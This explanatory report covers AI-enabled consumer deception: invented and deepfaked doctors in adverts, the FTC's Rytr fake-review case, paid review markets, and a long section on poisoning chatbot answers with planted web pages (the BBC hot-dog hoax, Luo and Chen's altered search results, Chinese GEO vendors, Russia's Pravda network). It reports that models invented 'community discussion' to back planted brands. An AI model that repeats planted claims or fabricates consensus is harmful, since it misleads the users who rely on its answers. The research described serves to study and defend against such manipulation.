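The sales depended on more than doctors. Customers in North America and Europe complained of misleading subscription charges, and the former employee said that diet products often promised impossible weight loss to get people to subscribe. Such promises probably sell better coming from a doctor, but the investigators had no data on how well the same adverts would have sold without one.

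### Kilo's reply

On 20 November, after reporters had started sending questions but before the investigation came out, Kilo announced that it was suspending sales of five apps and auditing its subsidiaries' marketing. Antipov says the company's new standards require evidence for medical claims, genuine reviews and labels on synthetic content.

Kilo's managers say they did not know about widespread harmful practices, and that the marketing of Kilo-related products was not coordinated at their level, according to BNS's *Teisėsauga pradėjo ikiteisminį tyrimą dėl „Kilo grupės“* (2026). This is possible, as Kilo only holds a stake in some of the companies. But Kilo says it provides start-ups with "growth infrastructure", and in its audited accounts it credits "aggressive user acquisition strategies" for much of its growth. It also spends more than half its revenue on marketing, so it has good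 reason to know what its adverts look like. None of this proves that any particular manager knew the doctors were invented.

BNS, a Lithuanian news agency, also reports that the country's Financial Crime Investigation Service opened a criminal inquiry into suspected fraud and credit fraud on 8 December.

### Doctors with followers

Other synthetic doctors build an audience by posting videos. AI matters more here because a stock photograph can't talk, and before AI avatars somebody would have had to hire an actor for every clip. In January 2026, Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* identified more than two dozen accounts that featured such doctors. The best known is Dr Valentine, an avatar in surgical scrubs whose account promotes hydrogen peroxide and has more than 1.3 million followers. The president of the Canadian Medical Association called the account's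 claims about hydrogen peroxide "misleading and disturbing".

A health writer named Coffman, who has a rare disease, tried to warn a relative about Valentine. The relative replied that "this is a doctor and you're not". Trusting a doctor over other people about medicine is usually sensible, but it failed here because anyone can now create an avatar dressed as a doctor.

Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) counted 232 Facebook pages and profiles in English and Spanish that posted AI-made health content, including claims that fruit can starve cancer. Together they had 81.5 million followers, though many people may follow several. Antipov also reports that some fake specialists on Instagram had blue verification badges, which the platform itself uses to signal credibility.

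### Deepfakes of real physicians

A deepfake is an AI-made video or recording that copies a real person's face or voice. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German physician and television presenter, is one of the doctors most often copied in deepfakes. Walsroder Zeitung's *Medfakes* describes a video in which he appears to tell the news programme Tagesschau that people can get rid of diabetes at home in 17 hours. *Hirschhausen-Deepfakes* (Wannenmacher, 2026) cites the consumer warning site Watchlist Internet, which counted about 4,700 AI fakes of him recommending miracle cures.

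These adverts cost people money. *Hirschhausen als Lockvogel für Betrüger* (Karkos, 2026) reports that a pensioner in Berlin paid €236 for fake drops. *Deepfake‑Ärzte verkaufen erfundene Medikamente* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that the Canadian broadcaster CBC found adverts with cloned doctors had led some patients to stop real treatment.

Checking a medical register should expose an invented doctor, but not an advert that copies a real one. Someone who looks up Elizabeth Hartman should find no endocrinologist who matches the advert, whereas Hirschhausen's qualifications are genuine. However, a real doctor can complain and go to court. A court has ordered Meta to act on the Hirschhausen fakes, but Wannenmacher found in September 2026 that the adverts had not disappeared.

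### What Meta forbids and what outsiders can see

Meta declined to comment on the record about Kilo. Its spokesperson pointed Silverman to the published rules for users and for advertisers, and said that advertisers must follow both, as well as the law. The rules forbid deceptive advertising, and Spanish law forbids posing as a health professional. To test enforcement, Maldita.es reported 100 of the Kilo-linked adverts to Meta as breaches of Spain's criminal code, and Meta acted on 22 of them.

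Under the cost formula for a working fake, a removal rate of 22% would raise an advertiser's other costs by only 28%, even if Meta removed the adverts before anyone saw them, but these adverts were already running when Maldita.es reported them. Removing single adverts also lets the advertiser keep advertising. Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures*, an earlier investigation of adverts that misused real doctors' names and pictures, found that Meta and Google took down adverts but left most of the accounts behind them active.

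Meta was also better placed than any Facebook user to notice that Dr Hartman had 40 faces. A user sees one advert at a time, while Meta holds all 3,000 and could find them by searching for the name.

Outsiders know this much because Meta's Ad Library lets anyone look up adverts. It gives the number of times Meta showed them in the EU but has no comparable figures for the US or Canada, so the investigators could not measure the market that mattered most to Kilo. They also had to estimate the cost of the adverts, and the library doesn't record how many people bought the product.

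The EU's Digital Services Act requires big platforms to name who paid for each advert and who benefits from it. But Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, about apps that make fake nude pictures, found that Meta had accepted names such as "ddd" and "111". Meta's advert archive is still useful for finding patterns. AI Forensics' *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) used it to identify more than 46,000 adverts for unapproved drugs and deceptive health claims, which Meta had shown to Europeans over 292 million times since 2023.

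In early December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little to protect users from scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, as Wannenmacher (2026) reports in *Facebook und Instagram zeigten laut EU milliardenfach Betrugswerbung*. A fine could exceed €12 billion, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas acusa a Meta de no frenar los anuncios fraudulentos* (2026).

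## AI-written customer reviews and the Rytr case

Kilo's adverts also carried inauthentic customer reviews, which a person or a chatbot could have written. The best-documented American case clearly involved AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused a small company, Rytr, of selling software for making false reviews. The FTC made Rytr give up the tool, then cancelled the ban a year later. Its commissioners disagreed about whether a company is responsible for what customers do with such a tool.

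### From a product name to a satisfied customer

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 templates for text such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. From April 2021, well before ChatGPT, these included one called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, users picked a language and a tone, such as "convincing", "worried" or "funny", then entered a name and a title for the review. They could request up to three versions at a time.

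One user typed "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the title. Rytr wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. When the inputs were "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair", it wrote as a homeowner whose contractor had charged a fair price, handled the insurance paperwork and checked the property for anything that might cause more damage during the work. In another review of a roofing firm, the supposed customer was a roofer by trade who had used the firm for over two years.

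The users had supplied none of these details. The tool added them because a language model writes what is likely to come next, and real reviews often mention things like shedding dogs and insurance forms. Such details also make a fake convincing, because readers assume only a customer could know about the insurance paperwork. A real customer who used the tool would have had to check every detail and remove whatever hadn't happened to them, which could be nearly all of the shampoo review.

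Rytr sold a subscription with unlimited text for $29 a month. According to the FTC, 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews. Of these, 114 had generated more than 1,000 and 24 more than 10,000, including one who had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Even if each of the other 629 generated only the minimum for their group, the total comes to about 455,000. Another subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, an average of one every 68 seconds. At $29 for the month, each of those reviews cost less than a tenth of a cent.

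### The ban and its reversal

The FTC accused Rytr of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, in two ways. The first charge was that Rytr gave its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold clothing with false wool labels. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, but the court still held the company responsible because it had given them the means to defraud their customers. The second charge was unfairness, because the FTC argued that the tool was likely to fill the market with fakes that shoppers couldn't recognise and had almost no legitimate use to offset this harm.

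Rytr agreed to settle. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*, the final order of December 2024 barred it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews or testimonials, and required 20 years of compliance reporting. The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) had backed the FTC's action in a public comment, arguing that the success of dishonest practices depends largely on how well the law is enforced. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

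By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the FTC had only one other commissioner. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December both commissioners voted to set the Rytr order aside, with the company's consent.

Their reasons are in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The commissioners recognised at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception:

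- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers. Rytr had not written any such material itself, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had used a false review made with its tool.
- Its product is inherently deceptive. The commissioners found that Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. The FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew this.

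On the unfairness claim, they found that the complaint offered no evidence that consumers were injured and too little to show that any injury outweighed the benefits. They concluded that an order that corrected no violation could only burden innovation.

Much of this comes from Ferguson's (2024) *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, published when the FTC first brought the case. He objected that someone could also use pencils, printers and word processors to write a false advertisement. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as a breach of copyright because people could also use it lawfully. He also thought it was too early to regulate AI, and that holding a company liable for a product that helps people write threatened free speech.

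### Honest drafts and 83,000 reviews

Ferguson and Holyoak were right that the FTC had not shown that anyone posted a review written by Rytr's tool. The number of reviews generated is only weak evidence of posting, because a user on a flat fee could generate many at no extra cost and discard most of them. The FTC had Rytr's usage records. If they included the text of the reviews, FTC staff could have searched for the same sentences on Google or Yelp, and even a few dozen matches would have made the case much stronger.

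The argument from honest use is weaker. Ferguson's honest user is a customer who finds writing difficult and wants help with a first draft, and who needs only one review of a roofer. One subscriber generated hundreds of reviews of garage door companies in 13 cities, and it's hard to see why an honest customer would need those. Another signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name matched the address.

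The 2025 order also claims that the FTC's complaint recognised that the tool was useful for producing an editable first draft. The paragraph it cites says only that the tool generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". Neither side had evidence about how most subscribers used the tool, since the complaint counts only heavy users.

Ferguson accepted that a supplier is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. Rytr's records might have supported a narrower case, that a company with 24 accounts producing more than 10,000 reviews each had reason to know its customers were using the tool to deceive. The remedy could then have been to close those accounts, limit reviews per user or confine the tool to details the user had typed in. Holyoak complained that the settlement's ban on any review service went too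 far, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. The FTC had argued that the tool itself was illegal, the broadest theory available, and had no narrower theory to fall back on when that one failed.

The ban would probably have made little difference to the supply of fake reviews. It covered only services dedicated to writing reviews or marketed for that purpose, and by 2025 any general chatbot could write a fake review.

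### ChatGPT's words under real customers' names

Lambency Detailing, a car detailing business in Singapore, used ChatGPT to write fake customer reviews of itself, according to *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) by CCCS, the country's competition and consumer regulator (now called CCS). For two years the company posted five-star reviews on Sgcarmart, a site for buying and selling cars. ChatGPT tailored each review to the work the company had done for a particular customer, and the company posted it under that customer's name without asking.

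These reviews were harder to spot than Rytr's because the customers and the jobs were real and only the opinions were made up. The company could post them without an account because Sgcarmart let anyone submit a review through a QR code. The scheme came to light when a customer found a review in her own name. The regulator confirmed seven more cases in which fake reviews carried customers' names, car registration numbers and photographs of their cars. Its software also picked out dates on which suspicious five-star reviews had arrived in bulk.

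Lambency's owner promised to stop posting fake reviews, tell affected customers and publish notices about the fakes for six months. Sgcarmart said it was looking into confirming reviewers by text message or email. A text message check would have required a phone number for each review, and Lambency presumably had no access to its customers' phones.

### What the Consumer Review Rule forbids

While it was pursuing Rytr, the FTC was finishing a rule aimed at businesses that use fake reviews. The Consumer Review Rule, which took effect in October 2024, forbids businesses to write, buy or sell fake reviews, including reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. It also forbids paying for positive reviews, hiding a reviewer's connection to the company, and suppressing negative reviews. A business that posts a false review breaks the rule whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so the FTC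 doesn't have to prove which one did.

The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule carries a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. If a court counted each review as a violation, 100 fake reviews could cost a business up to $5.3 million.

Enforcement of the rule started slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it didn't name. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the agency had alleged a breach of the rule only once before, in a case against a company called Growth Cave. That case was mainly about false earnings claims, but it included testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, instead counts the warning letters as the first public enforcement action.

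In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sells supplements that are supposed to make children and teenagers taller. According to the FTC, the company's employees and vendors wrote some of its reviews, and the company gave customers free products or discounts for writing five-star ones. MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment* reports that the company also ran fake social media profiles.

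The largest case so far is against Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued in May 2026. According to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged "Fake Local" Lead Generation Scheme*, they allege that it created more than 15,000 fictitious business profiles on Google Search and Google Maps. Each profile looked like a local plumber, electrician or garage door company. People who rang the local number reached a call centre, sometimes in the Philippines, which promised to send a technician. The company had no technicians of its own, and in many cases nobody came.

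The five-star reviews on these profiles came from the owner, employees and their relatives, or from sellers of fake reviews, according to Inside Privacy, and photographs of real people made them look genuine. The FTC alleges that their purpose was partly to dilute one-star reviews from people who had actually called. The arithmetic explains why a company would need so many. To raise the average of *n* one-star reviews to a target *T*, it must add

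k = n(T − 1) / (5 − T)

five-star reviews. A target of 4.5 takes seven fakes for every genuine one-star review, and 4.8 takes 19. A chatbot would save some typing here, but the FTC's account of the case doesn't mention AI. The scheme had been running since at least 2018.

Two later FTC cases also involved reviews. According to Newsroom America, a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation in October 2026, and the FTC accuses the company of defrauding people who had sought its help against sextortion (blackmail with intimate pictures), partly through deceptive reviews. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, suppressed negative reviews.

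The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies directly, up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, a much bigger threat to a large platform than the American penalty. It has also put more pressure on the sites that host reviews, leading Google, for example, to promise sanctions against businesses that benefit from fakes. It has opened several investigations into some of the largest companies involved. Yet *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, an undercover investigation by the consumer group Which?, found hundreds of businesses buying five-star reviews, with brokers charging as little as £4 each.

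### The people paid to post

*Five Stars Only*, Osborne's (2026) report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes a black market in reviews that operates openly. Sellers on Amazon and businesses listed on Google Maps look for reviewers, often on Facebook, and offer free products or commissions for five-star ratings. Specialised websites do the same on a larger scale, using people or bots.

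Reviewers usually buy the product first, as Walsh found on Amazon. After they send the seller a screenshot of the review, they get their money back, sometimes with a small commission. Sherry He, then a PhD candidate at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated that Facebook groups carried 4.8 million posts a year recruiting people to review Amazon products, according to The Walrus' *Fake Reviews Have Become the Internet's Perfect Crime*. Her estimate leaves out private channels.

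Sellers of fake reviews now use AI as well as people. In September 2026 Singapore's regulator accused one supplier of providing fake reviews to about 100 businesses. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), the supplier allegedly used AI to write reviews, paid people recruited on the messaging app Telegram to post them, and let clients manage their ratings on a dashboard. The supplier still needed people, presumably because it needed their accounts to get the reviews published.

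Prices in Singapore fit this explanation. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) found six businesses that had commissioned fake reviews from two suppliers, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator. *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) found listings at S$1 to S$2 a review. Even S$1 is hundreds of times what the handbag subscriber paid Rytr per review.

Osborne wants regulators to make review sites and social networks punish sellers and brokers more severely. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but it has made no finding against the company. Amazon points to its lawsuits against review brokers, two of which it filed in April 2024. Those lawsuits don't settle the question, because a platform can want to get rid of brokers and still earn money from the sales their reviews bring in.

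### Counting fake reviews

The base rate of fake reviews is hard to measure because the text alone rarely shows which reviews are fake. A study of doctor reviews in India got around this problem thanks to a security flaw in the review site. The site invited patients to leave a review after an appointment, but the flaw let clinic staff post reviews themselves, some of them posing as patients. According to SFU News' *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (2026), the researchers looked at 35,000 reviews from 2015 to 2017 and verified 8,313 as fake.

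That is 24%, a high figure for a site that tied reviews to appointments. It may be too low, because a fake posted in some other way would have counted as genuine. But it covers one site in one country, in a field where private clinics compete hard for patients. Nothing suggests the share is the same for kettles or restaurants. The reviews also all date from before ChatGPT, so people wrote the fakes.

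Platforms publish how many reviews they remove, but these totals are weak evidence of how many fakes remain. If a platform catches a share *r* of its fakes and removes *R* of them, R(1 − r)/r remain. A platform that removed a million fakes would have 250,000 left if it caught 80% of them, and nine million if it caught 10%. Removals could rise because the platform caught a larger share of fakes, because more fakes were posted, or both.

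Estimating the share that AI wrote is harder still. Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, and even a perfect detector couldn't tell whether a review was fake. It would flag an honest customer who asked a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, and miss the TruHeight employees if they wrote their reviews without AI. Aishwarya Deep Shukla, who led the Indian study, says that AI is helping real people write fuller and more useful reviews, and also helping fraudsters produce detailed fakes in bulk. Rytr's records show that its subscribers generated hundreds of thousands of reviews between the tool's launch in April 2021 and the FTC's complaint in 2024, but not how many of them shoppers saw.

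### What readers make of them

The FTC said in its Rytr complaint that shoppers would find it "difficult or impossible" to tell the tool's reviews from real ones, but it cited no test of this. The Indian study offers the best evidence on how readers react to fakes. In a random sample of 5,000 reviews, Shukla's team found that the fake ones were longer than the genuine ones and gave more detail about symptoms, diagnoses, medication and treatment. They also received more "helpful" votes and scored higher on a measure of perceived trustworthiness.

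According to Shukla, people choosing a doctor want to read a story, but real patients don't want to publish their medical history. A real patient might write only that the doctor was helpful. Someone inventing a patient has no privacy to protect, so they can write the story readers want. Rytr's tool added the same sort of detail automatically, such as the insurance paperwork and the shinier coat.

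The explanation is plausible, but votes are an imperfect measure of trust. Clinics that were willing to post fake reviews could have voted for them too, and longer reviews may collect more votes regardless of who wrote them. The study also did not test whether people could tell real reviews from fakes. The votes do suggest that fakes could make up more than 24% of the reviews readers saw, if the site put those voted most helpful at the top.

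The finding may not apply to other products either. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo has no reason to hold back details, so honest reviews should include more of them and fakes should stand out less, both to readers and to anyone looking for warning signs.

The study also doesn't show how fake reviews affect purchases, since the researchers did not track which doctors people went on to choose. In surveys, people report using reviews a great deal. Osborne cites research in which reviews strongly influenced the decisions of about 70% of consumers. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that almost half of the people who read reviews always or nearly always check them before buying something for the first time. These self-reported habits don't show how many sales a batch of fake reviews would bring in.

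Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports a George Mason University study suggesting that businesses can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust by using fake positive reviews. This is a greater danger for a dentist who depends on local patients than for Premium Home Service, which allegedly used scores of invented company names and could drop any that got a bad reputation.

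Shukla advises patients to look for themes that recur across many reviews and to be wary of unusually intimate medical detail. The first tip works only if most of the reviews are genuine, since a clinic can repeat the same themes across its fake reviews. Osborne doubts that educating consumers helps much. Shukla also wants sites to accept reviews only from people who have had an appointment, while letting them stay anonymous. The Indian site already asked for reviews after appointments, so the requirement helps only if clinic staff can't submit reviews through the same process.

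## False claims planted on the web for chatbots to repeat

Shoppers can now ask a chatbot which product to buy instead of reading reviews. The chatbot searches the web, reads a few pages and recommends a product, so a seller can try to influence it by planting pages for it to find. Companies sell this as generative engine optimisation (GEO), named after search engine optimisation, the older trade of moving websites up Google's results. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing, such as making a company's own website clearer. But some providers publish false claims, and propagandists may be doing the same.

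### How a chatbot answers from the web

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, so it needs a search engine for anything recent or obscure. The system turns the user's question into search queries, ranks the pages it finds and passes the top ones to the model, which writes an answer with a few links. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), these systems write new queries for every answer, rank pages by how closely they match those queries in meaning, and cite mostly from the top of that ranking, which differs from Google's and Bing's.

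A page can closely match a question and still be false. A false page on a popular subject competes with many better ones, but on an obscure subject it may be the only page that fits, and so rank first. Researchers call this shortage of relevant pages a data void.

Search results show where each page comes from, so a reader who sees a company praising itself on its own website can discount the praise. A chatbot merges its sources into one answer and, as *GEO-Flag* (2026) points out, shows much less about where they came from, so the company's praise reads like the chatbot's own judgement.

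Links to sources don't always help people judge whether an answer is credible. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations in which users compared the answers of two AI search systems. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims.

### Thomas Germain's hot dog title

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, heard from a search expert that a single blog post could change what chatbots tell people. To test this, he published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. The rest of the list mixed invented journalists with real ones who had agreed to take part.

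Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that both the Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results copied his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Germain also wrote an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and when his Scientific American interviewer searched for the subject, Google's AI Overview named two of the officers he had invented.

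Germain had picked questions that nobody else had answered. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take his title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain thinks the main reason is that his page was no longer the only one on the subject. By then, his BBC article had repeated the claim while explaining that it was false, and several blogs had picked it up.

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo checked later, Google's AI Overview said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT dismissed the claim when pressed. The change may be due as much to publicity as to any technical fix, since articles about the hoax had filled the information gap that let it work.

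On 15 May 2026, Google updated its documentation to say that its spam policies also cover AI answers in Search, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google says it was only clarifying rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Sites that break the policies can rank lower or disappear from the results, Gizmodo reports. The policies work best against mass-produced pages, and a single article on a personal website gives a spam filter little to detect.

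Germain also found commercial examples. One AI answer falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects". Answers about Turkish hair transplant clinics and gold-backed retirement accounts drew on press releases from the companies they recommended.

### How far a few pages can move an answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested planted pages more systematically. They published nine articles about an invented concept, each containing distinctive, traceable phrases, and put the same questions to ten AI search services every day for a week. Eight services cited the articles. From the day each of these services first cited them, 63% of answers cited at least one article and 32% contained at least one of the phrases.

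The researchers also published articles on a question of opinion that people had already discussed widely. Only three services cited these articles, and the equivalent figures were 19% and 3.5%. The topics differed in more than the amount of existing coverage, so the comparison does not prove that a data void caused the difference. But nine of ten further invented topics also appeared in at least one service's answers. Some services were still citing the articles four days after the researchers deleted them on the eleventh day.

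The chance that a planted claim reaches a user is the product of two others:

P(claim in answer) = P(pages reach the model) × P(model repeats the claim, given that they do)

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested whether altered search results lead chatbots to recommend an invented brand. For each of 225 real products, from phones to restaurants, they saved ten pages of search results. They then replaced the main brand in some of the pages with an invented one and changed nothing else, so only the swap could explain a recommendation for the invented brand. They gave the pages to twelve models, which answered as shopping assistants.

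| Pages given to the model | Answers recommending the invented brand |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Ten unaltered pages | 0% |
| One altered page, ranked first | 2% to 27%, depending on the model |
| One altered page, ranked second to tenth | 1% to 4% |
| First three pages altered | 13% to 74%, with an average of 43% |

The results for a single altered page cover only the six models whose weights anyone can download. The invented brand ranked first in 57% of the answers that included it. With three altered pages, invented restaurants and other places to eat appeared in answers 82% of the time, but invented phones and computers only 23%. Luo and Chen's explanation is that models are less likely to include an invented brand when they already have good information about the real ones.

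These rates assume that the planted pages already rank at the top of the results. The altered pages also kept their original web addresses, so the invented brand benefited from the reputation of real websites. An unknown seller on the live web would do worse, though perhaps not by much where the top result is a forum or a blog platform. Over half of the first-ranked pages in the study came from sites where anyone with an account can post.

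The models also added false evidence of their own, creating the appearance of consensus without any fake accounts. Answers that recommended the invented brand mentioned other people's approval 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that did not, and some cited "community discussion" that appeared in none of the altered pages.

Luo and Chen tried four defences, and none worked well. Telling the models to be sceptical made the six commercial ones recommend the invented brand more often, by an average of 24 percentage points. Ranking pages by the credibility of their source helped every model, but removed only a sixth of the fakes.

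Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to choose between skincare products with identical ratings and prices, one from a well-known brand and the others from invented brands. The models chose an invented brand about 4% of the time, but 73% of the time when its description included made-up clinical evidence. Adding the evidence had about the same effect as raising the product's customer rating by 0.17 stars.

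When nine invented brands all made such claims, the models recommended the well-known brand 94% of the time, because claims that every seller can make for free don't help tell sellers apart. Each seller still had a reason to lie, since an invented brand that made no such claim got no recommendations once its rivals made them. The models saw only short descriptions written by the researchers, so the experiment can't show how much independent reviews would have helped.

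### The trade in chatbot answers

China has the best-documented market for this service. On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme showed an industry insider inventing the Apollo-9, a fitness wristband with impossible specifications. He used a program called Liqing to publish more than ten articles about it, Caixin Global (2026) reports. The articles included reviews by fictional customers and praise from fictional experts, according to China Media Project (2026). Two chatbots then ranked the wristband among their top choices, though accounts differ on whether this took hours or days. TechRepublic's *China Probe* quotes the operator, whom CCTV had filmed with a hidden camera: "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]".

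The service can be very cheap. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, in China and elsewhere, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts, and an hour later the chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often the service works.

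For *GEOHunter* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company, identified the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They found a network of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and an estimated 466,357 paid articles, most of them for ordinary products such as cosmetics and bicycles. Software did most of the classifying, and a human checker agreed with it on 89% of a sample.

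Hardly anyone follows these accounts. On the video platform Bilibili, the median account had nine followers. The accounts don't need followers because chatbots repeat their claims to users, which removes most of the work of distribution.

The team then put buyers' questions to nine AI assistants, including Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages they cited came from the network. The low figure counts only pages by accounts that the team had identified, while the high one also includes any page that named a client, some of which were genuine coverage. In a separate round of questions, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named the leading brand in the category. (The ChatGPT results come from models released in 2024, and current ones may behave differently.)

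Buying more articles did not seem to help. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five product categories and in at most 17% in four others, and neither the number of articles nor the strength of the leading brand explained the difference. The study did not compare these clients with ones who had stopped paying, and some would have appeared anyway. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on GEO, also reports low confidence that even honest optimisation gives lasting results across several chatbots. Vendors who promise reliable placement are probably overselling it.

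Chinese law requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising, and the country's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI after the CCTV programme. One of its bulletins named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues say officials have targeted individual vendors and articles, but a single client's articles can come from almost 200 accounts.

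After the CCTV broadcast, the network changed its headlines, but the number of accounts posting each month did not fall. Headlines promising a ranking, the format CCTV had exposed, appeared on 50% of its main Bilibili accounts' paid articles in December 2025 and 18% in September 2026. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), found that providers had switched to milder descriptions of their work, such as "source management". They still prove delivery by asking a chatbot about the client before and after the work.

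A public record can counteract planted praise. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm that used the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised it, although some answers also cited an article defending the firm.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for truth, is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Some have only about 1,000 visitors a month, DW reports. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

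A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as false in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

The Al Jazeera opinion piece *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* objected that NewsGuard would not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. It also said that two-thirds of the prompts either tried to provoke falsehoods or presented them as facts, and that NewsGuard had counted answers urging caution about unverified claims as disinformation. If so, NewsGuard's 33.5% figure overstates how often chatbots endorsed the claims and is a poor guide to what people with ordinary questions would see.

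A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated such claims much less often. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked websites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Those citations appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the main danger may be the uneven quality of information online rather than foreign manipulation.

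The two tests used different prompts, chatbots and scoring, so they don't show whether chatbots had improved in between. The data-void explanation doesn't rule out grooming. A void explains why a planted page gets through, but someone still had to publish the page. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes both deliberate grooming and false stories that reach chatbots after spreading through fringe outlets. The Harvard finding fits Liu and colleagues' results, which found that planted articles worked best on topics nobody else had written about. If voids are the main problem, more good reporting on neglected subjects should help more than blocking the 150 websites, because their owners can open new ones.

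In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported that five chatbots repeated or legitimised pro-Russian narratives in 16.6% of answers, according to *El SEO ya tiene sucesor y tu chatbot es el objetivo* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web. Demos based its prompts on articles from R-FBI, an outlet under EU sanctions. Like the two earlier tests, this one measured how chatbots respond to questions about Russian propaganda, not how often people ask such questions.

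## Fake track records: investment clubs and staged Polymarket wins

People who distrust reviews and chatbots can still look at track records. Some frauds use selective disclosure, showing only the successes from a larger set of attempts or accounts. Others invent the results, as a group of WhatsApp investment clubs and a marketing campaign for the betting site Polymarket did in two well-documented recent cases.

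### Ten right out of ten

Suppose someone runs *N* personas, each of which publishes *n* predictions about whether a share will rise or fall. If every prediction is a coin flip, a persona gets them all right with probability 1/2^n, so the expected number of flawless records is

N / 2^n

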